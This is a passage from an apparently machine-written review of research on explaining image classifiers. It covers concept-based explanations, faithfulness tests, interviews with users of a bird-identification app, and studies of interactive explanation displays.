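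So low learnability is a good reason to ask for direct evidence, though it doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that high learnability doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. For example, the easiest of the five concepts for "indoor store" was "shanties", at 72.5%. The researchers suggest using image generators to add or remove a concept and checking whether the model's output changes.

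### The study with readers

To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants on Mechanical Turk and adapted HIVE's interface. Participants saw a photograph, ticked the concepts they could find in it, and watched the scores of four unnamed scenes change as they did so. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Twenty-five people saw explanations with 8 concepts, 25 saw explanations with 16, and 50 saw explanations with 32. The other 25 saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

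The practice question shows that one concept can change the answer. With "wall" and "person" ticked, scene 3 leads scene 1 by 6.46 to 4.81. The photograph also shows a floor. When the reader ticks "floor" too, scene 1 rises to 6.44 and scene 3 drops to 4.22, so scene 1 becomes the answer.

| Display | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per image | Model's output found |
|---|---|---|---|
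| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Random guessing would identify the model's output 25% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts have little or no advantage over examples, which take less time. With 25 people per group and standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, the difference between 64.8% and 60.0% could easily be due to chance.

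The last column measures different things in different rows. For the example photographs, it gives the share of correct choices. For the concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated which scene scored highest given the concepts each person had ticked. They used only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the model's actual output, so a reader who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, and the missing 35 points or so come entirely from mistakes in ticking. On ordinary photographs, even correct ticks would sometimes lead to the wrong scene. The concept-based explanations therefore did not clearly beat a few example photographs, even under favourable conditions.

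It is also a demanding way to use an explanation. A program could tick the concepts using existing labels or its own detectors, so that the reader only had to check them. But if it also displayed the totals, the task would become trivial, as it would have if people had been shown ProtoPNet's totals.

### The limit of 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose an upper limit of 32 concepts, far fewer than existing methods such as IBD, which uses 660, and Concept Bottleneck, which uses 112. The study's accuracy figures don't support that limit, since accuracy was practically the same with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, and the researchers did not test the task with more than 32.

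Part of the case for the limit is that people recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew. They also spent less time on each, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. But the longer lists also contained more obscure items. One list of 32 included "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", and had separate boxes for "pot" and "flowerpot" and for "stairs" and "stairway". People may have missed these in a list of any length because they were small or ambiguous. Such concepts often had small weights, which may be why missing them did not reduce accuracy. The recognition figure also leaves out wrong ticks, so someone who ticked every box would have scored 100%.

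The other evidence for the limit comes from asking participants how many concepts they would prefer. They saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's predictions, with more concepts giving more matches, and chose one of those sizes. Of the choices, 28% were for 8 concepts, 33% for 16 and 21% for 32, which adds up to 82%. Only 6% were for 64. This is decent evidence that laypeople don't want very long lists. The exact limit is less certain, because people offered a range of sizes may avoid the extremes, and a range from 16 to 256 might have produced a higher limit.

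For the photographs in the study, 8 concepts worked as well as 32 and took less than half the time. The argument for a longer list is that it matches the model more often on other photographs, but the study's selection of photographs removed that advantage from the task.

Ramaswamy and colleagues make three recommendations: choose a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, use only concepts that are easier to learn than the categories they explain, and keep the number of concepts under 32. They admit that only the last is easy to follow, because few datasets have concept labels, and they call for more datasets that do. The second is the most doubtful, because it would exclude the concept of a toilet from explanations of bathrooms.

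They also note that they tested each method in a single setting and that their participants knew little about machine learning. They expect developers to accept longer explanations than laypeople would, but don't expect expertise in machine learning to affect how well people spot concepts. Expertise in the subject of the photographs might affect this, since an ornithologist would probably recognise more of the 112 bird concepts than an online worker.

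### Faithfulness and understanding in later work

Many newer methods look for recurring patterns in the model's internal activity instead of using labelled concepts. They show each pattern to the user as a set of similar image regions. This avoids a fixed vocabulary, but the user has to work out what the regions have in common.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested whether such explanations are faithful to what the model computes. They added up the concept scores and weights that a method gives and compared the result with the model's real output for every category. They also checked the tests that earlier researchers had used. One still gave a perfect result after Kumar and Ahuja replaced the weights of a perfect explanation with random numbers, because it did not use the weights.

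Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per category. The best explanation placed about 20% of the probability on the wrong categories. The next two misplaced 38% and 43%, and the remaining four between 63% and 93%. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. That is a strict standard for someone who only wants to know why the top category ranked first, since several of these explanations matched the model's top category about 99% of the time. Only two methods improved steadily with more concepts, and their gains levelled off.

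HU-MCD, the method that misplaced 38%, is also relatively easy for people to understand. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025). It finds concepts using a program that outlines whole objects and their parts. They showed 41 participants a photograph with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts it belonged to. Participants were right 70.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% and 31.2% for two older methods. This is good evidence that people can recognise the concepts, but participants were not asked to use them to predict the model's output.

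In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a new model designed to give faithful explanations. Its concept contributions add up exactly to its score for each category, and its accuracy on ImageNet was less than three percentage points below that of comparable models without concepts. In one example, the model misclassified a basketball scene as volleyball, and the explanation attributed the error to concepts that supported both categories, such as balls and jerseys.

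The model has at least 8,192 concepts, but only a few are active in any one part of an image. In one study, 38 volunteers rated these concepts as easier to interpret than the individual channels of a similar network. The volunteers only gave ratings on a five-point scale, so the study did not test whether they could use the concepts to spot the basketball error themselves.

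## What users want from explanations, and whether it helps them

HIVE's participants wanted explanations even though these had helped them little. At the end of each study, after participants had seen their scores, Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds for science or education, 8.2 points more for medium-risk uses such as grocery checkouts, and 10.9 points more for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

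The breakdown in *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* suggests that these figures may partly reflect how accurate people think any model should be, not only how much they value explanations. In the six main agreement studies, participants used models that were between 66.7% and 81.7% accurate. For high-risk uses, they wanted the alternative to be between 84% and 89% accurate, whichever model they had seen. The extra accuracy they wanted was therefore largest for the weakest model, BagNet on ImageNet (17.5 points), and smallest for the strongest, ProtoTree (5.1 points). People also disagreed widely. Some wrote that they wanted to be able to question the model's reasoning, while others would have switched for one extra percentage point.

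Kim and colleagues also asked participants three times how well they understood the model's reasoning, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.7 out of 5 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after participants saw their scores. One wrote, "I thought I would do a bit better!" This last rating fell by an average of about 0.4 in the agreement studies but only 0.1 in the distinction studies. People who had done little better than chance still rated their understanding above fair, so such ratings are weak evidence that an explanation works.

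### Interviews with users of a bird app

HIVE's participants were paid to judge bird photographs and had no other reason to care about the answers. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who had their own reasons to care. All used Merlin, a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The researchers chose participants who ranged from recent beginners at birding to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it. Each interview lasted about an hour.

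The interviewees said they were curious about almost everything on a list of questions about the app's data, accuracy and reasoning. But ten would not have made much effort to get the answers, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". All 20 wanted information they could act on. Eight asked for a display of the app's confidence in its answer before the interviewers had shown them any explanations.

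The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they mocked up four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of concepts with weights, and prototypes. They applied each to three real answers from the app. One answer was correct, one was a mistake an experienced birdwatcher might make, and one was a mistake a person would not make.

Learning was the most popular use. Fourteen interviewees wanted the explanations to teach them which features to look for, so they could identify birds without the app. Seven would have used them to decide when to trust the app's answer, for example by checking whether a listed feature was in the photograph. Four wanted to learn how to take better photographs or recordings for the app. Three with a strong background in AI wanted to send corrections to the developers, for instance by tapping a highlighted piece of tree and marking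 it as "not a part of the bird".

Fourteen interviewees named prototypes as their favourite. They liked seeing a boxed part of their own bird next to a matching part of a known one, which resembled how birdwatchers teach each other. They also liked concepts, though some found the numbers overwhelming and others wanted birdwatchers' terms such as "wingbar" in place of "white body". Ten complained that the heatmaps were too coarse, often because they just highlighted the bird. Similar photographs were easy to understand but seemed to add little to the reference photographs already in the app.

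Prototypes also came first in a preference study that showed non-experts pictures of animals, described in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). Participants gave the prototype method, ProtoPNet, 1,045 ranking points, compared with 763 for a concept-based method and 643 for a heatmap method. The paper still warns against evaluating explanations with simple satisfaction questionnaires.

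### How users check the app's answers

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, used the same interviews to study trust. Most interviewees thought Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten, and many trusted it because of the Cornell Lab's reputation. However, they did not accept every answer, and were more suspicious if the app named a species rare in the area or if the bird was one of the small brown ones that even experts confuse. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, looked for a bird the app had identified only by sound, or asked other birdwatchers. Four disregarded answers they could not confirm.

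Most of these checks require some knowledge of birds. Three beginners said they knew too little to judge the app. One said it had been perfect as far as they knew, but that they would not have recognised a mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest building experts' checks into such systems so that beginners can use them too.

The interviewees always used Merlin when they had the chance, but became more selective when the researchers described situations with higher stakes. In one, a vet needed to know the species of a sick bird before treating it. Some interviewees would have tried the app and then checked its answer elsewhere. Others doubted that it could identify a bird that a vet could not, or pointed out that its training photographs probably included few sick birds. All 20 interviewees were active users, so the study left out people who had tried Merlin and given up on it.

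These users had no explanation of the model's reasoning, but they checked its answers with information that HIVE's participants did not have, such as the name of the species and the location. For an app like Merlin, better reference pictures or a warning that a species is rare locally might therefore help users catch errors as much as a heatmap or a set of prototypes would.

### Why people like explanations that tested poorly

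The explanations the interviewees liked most had not done well in tests. People shown ProtoPNet's patches accepted more than half of its wrong predictions, and lists of concepts did not clearly do better than example photographs. The interviewees found the example photographs uninformative, but these had improved people's judgments in HIVE.

Part of the answer may be that only one of the interviewees' four uses for explanations, deciding when to trust an answer, resembles HIVE's tasks. A set of prototypes could teach someone to look at a wren's eyebrow without helping them notice that the model has misidentified the species. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations helped novices learn to tell birds apart, although each question offered only two species. But learning and catching errors overlap. One interviewee worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would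 teach beginners something false.

Many Merlin users also know more about birds than crowd workers do. A birdwatcher who reads "long beak" can see that the bird has a short one, and can reject a match between two feet because feet rarely distinguish species. This knowledge would make prototypes and concepts more useful to experienced users than to beginners, who need the most help.

Some evidence suggests that concepts can help people with the right task. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants identified birds from the CUB dataset. They were right 73% of the time on their own, 79% when they saw the model's answer, and 82% to 83% when they also saw its concepts. Only the groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help. In a second study, participants intervened on 33% of the concepts that conflicted with the dataset's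 labels and on 5% of those that agreed. They seem to have overlooked most of the model's mistakes, but the labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so some of the mistakes may not have been visible.

The mock-ups may also have made the explanations look better than real ones would. A designer can draw boxes around sensible parts of a bird and pair them with parts that look alike, whereas people in the study by Davoodi and colleagues accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's actual matches. Mock-ups also can't test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. One interviewee noticed that a heatmap had not highlighted the white eyebrow that distinguishes a marsh wren from a house wren, and thought this showed why Merlin had mistaken the first for the second. But the researchers had made that heatmap themselves, so it contained no information about the real cause. Two interviewees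 familiar with explanation methods questioned whether the displays would reflect how the app worked.

The interviews included no task with right and wrong answers, so they cannot show how much each of these differences matters. To find out, researchers would have to give birdwatchers real explanations and test how well they learn and catch errors.

Some interviewees feared that explanations would make people trust wrong answers, and a later experiment on language models supports this concern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers to difficult factual questions. Adding a written justification raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding links to sources instead lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68%.

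### Interactive explanations

If static displays are too crowded or too vague, letting people explore them might help. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, a study that Russakovsky co-authored, tested this with 24 people who had varied knowledge of birds and machine learning. They made mock-ups of heatmaps, concepts and prototypes, each in a static version and three interactive ones:

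- Filtering added a slider that hid or showed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Overlays appeared when the user pointed at something. Pointing at a heatmap or prototype brought up the name of the bird part, and pointing at a concept marked its place in the photograph.
- Editable images had six menus for changing parts of the bird, such as the colour of its wing. The prediction and the explanation changed in response.

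Every participant tried all 12 combinations, with about two minutes to explore each, and named the most and least important parts of the bird according to the explanation. Participants preferred overlays to static displays and editable images, and found that overlays made it easiest to connect regions of the photograph with names. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions, but with only 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

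Half of the participants found the editable images overwhelming. Six menus with two options each produce 64 possible birds, and changing several parts at once made it hard to tell which change had affected the prediction. In 61 of the 72 trials, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before trying another. Yet 20 of the 24 participants thought editing was useful for understanding the model more broadly, and six used it to work out what a confusing list of concepts meant. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time and starting from a static view that makes sense without interaction.

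They did not test whether interactivity helped people catch errors, but *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) did. Kim co-authored that study, but Russakovsky did not. The classifier compares patches of a bird photograph with patches of similar training photographs, and its explanation shows five training photographs with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, users could also choose which patches the model should use and see whether its prediction changed. In one example, the model misclassified a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, then classified it correctly when a user added the beak.

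Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the original prediction was right. They were correct 72.7% of the time with the static version and 73.6% with the interactive one, but the difference was not significant. The table shows how often they were correct when the prediction was right and when it was wrong.

| Display | Original prediction right | Original prediction wrong |
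|---|---|---|
| Static | 85.2% | 60.1% |
| Interactive, all cases | 86.8% | 59.4% |
| Interactive, prediction stayed the same | 90.8% | 52.6% |
| Interactive, prediction changed to another wrong species | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Interactive, prediction changed to the right species | – | 65.4% |

The last three rows suggest why interactivity made so little difference overall. Participants seem to have taken a stable prediction as a sign that the model was right and a changed one as a sign that it was wrong. This helped them when a correct prediction stayed the same or a wrong one changed, but misled them in the opposite cases.

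Even with the static version, these participants accepted only about 40% of wrong predictions, compared with 54% to 67% for the bird models in HIVE. They knew more about machine learning than HIVE's participants and could see the species names, so the explanation may not be the reason for the lower rate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why interaction added nothing. The birds were usually large and centred, so the model was already using the right part of the image, and for some photographs it could not identify the right species whichever patches the user chose. They expect interaction to help more with cluttered scenes, where a model is more likely to use the wrong part of the image.
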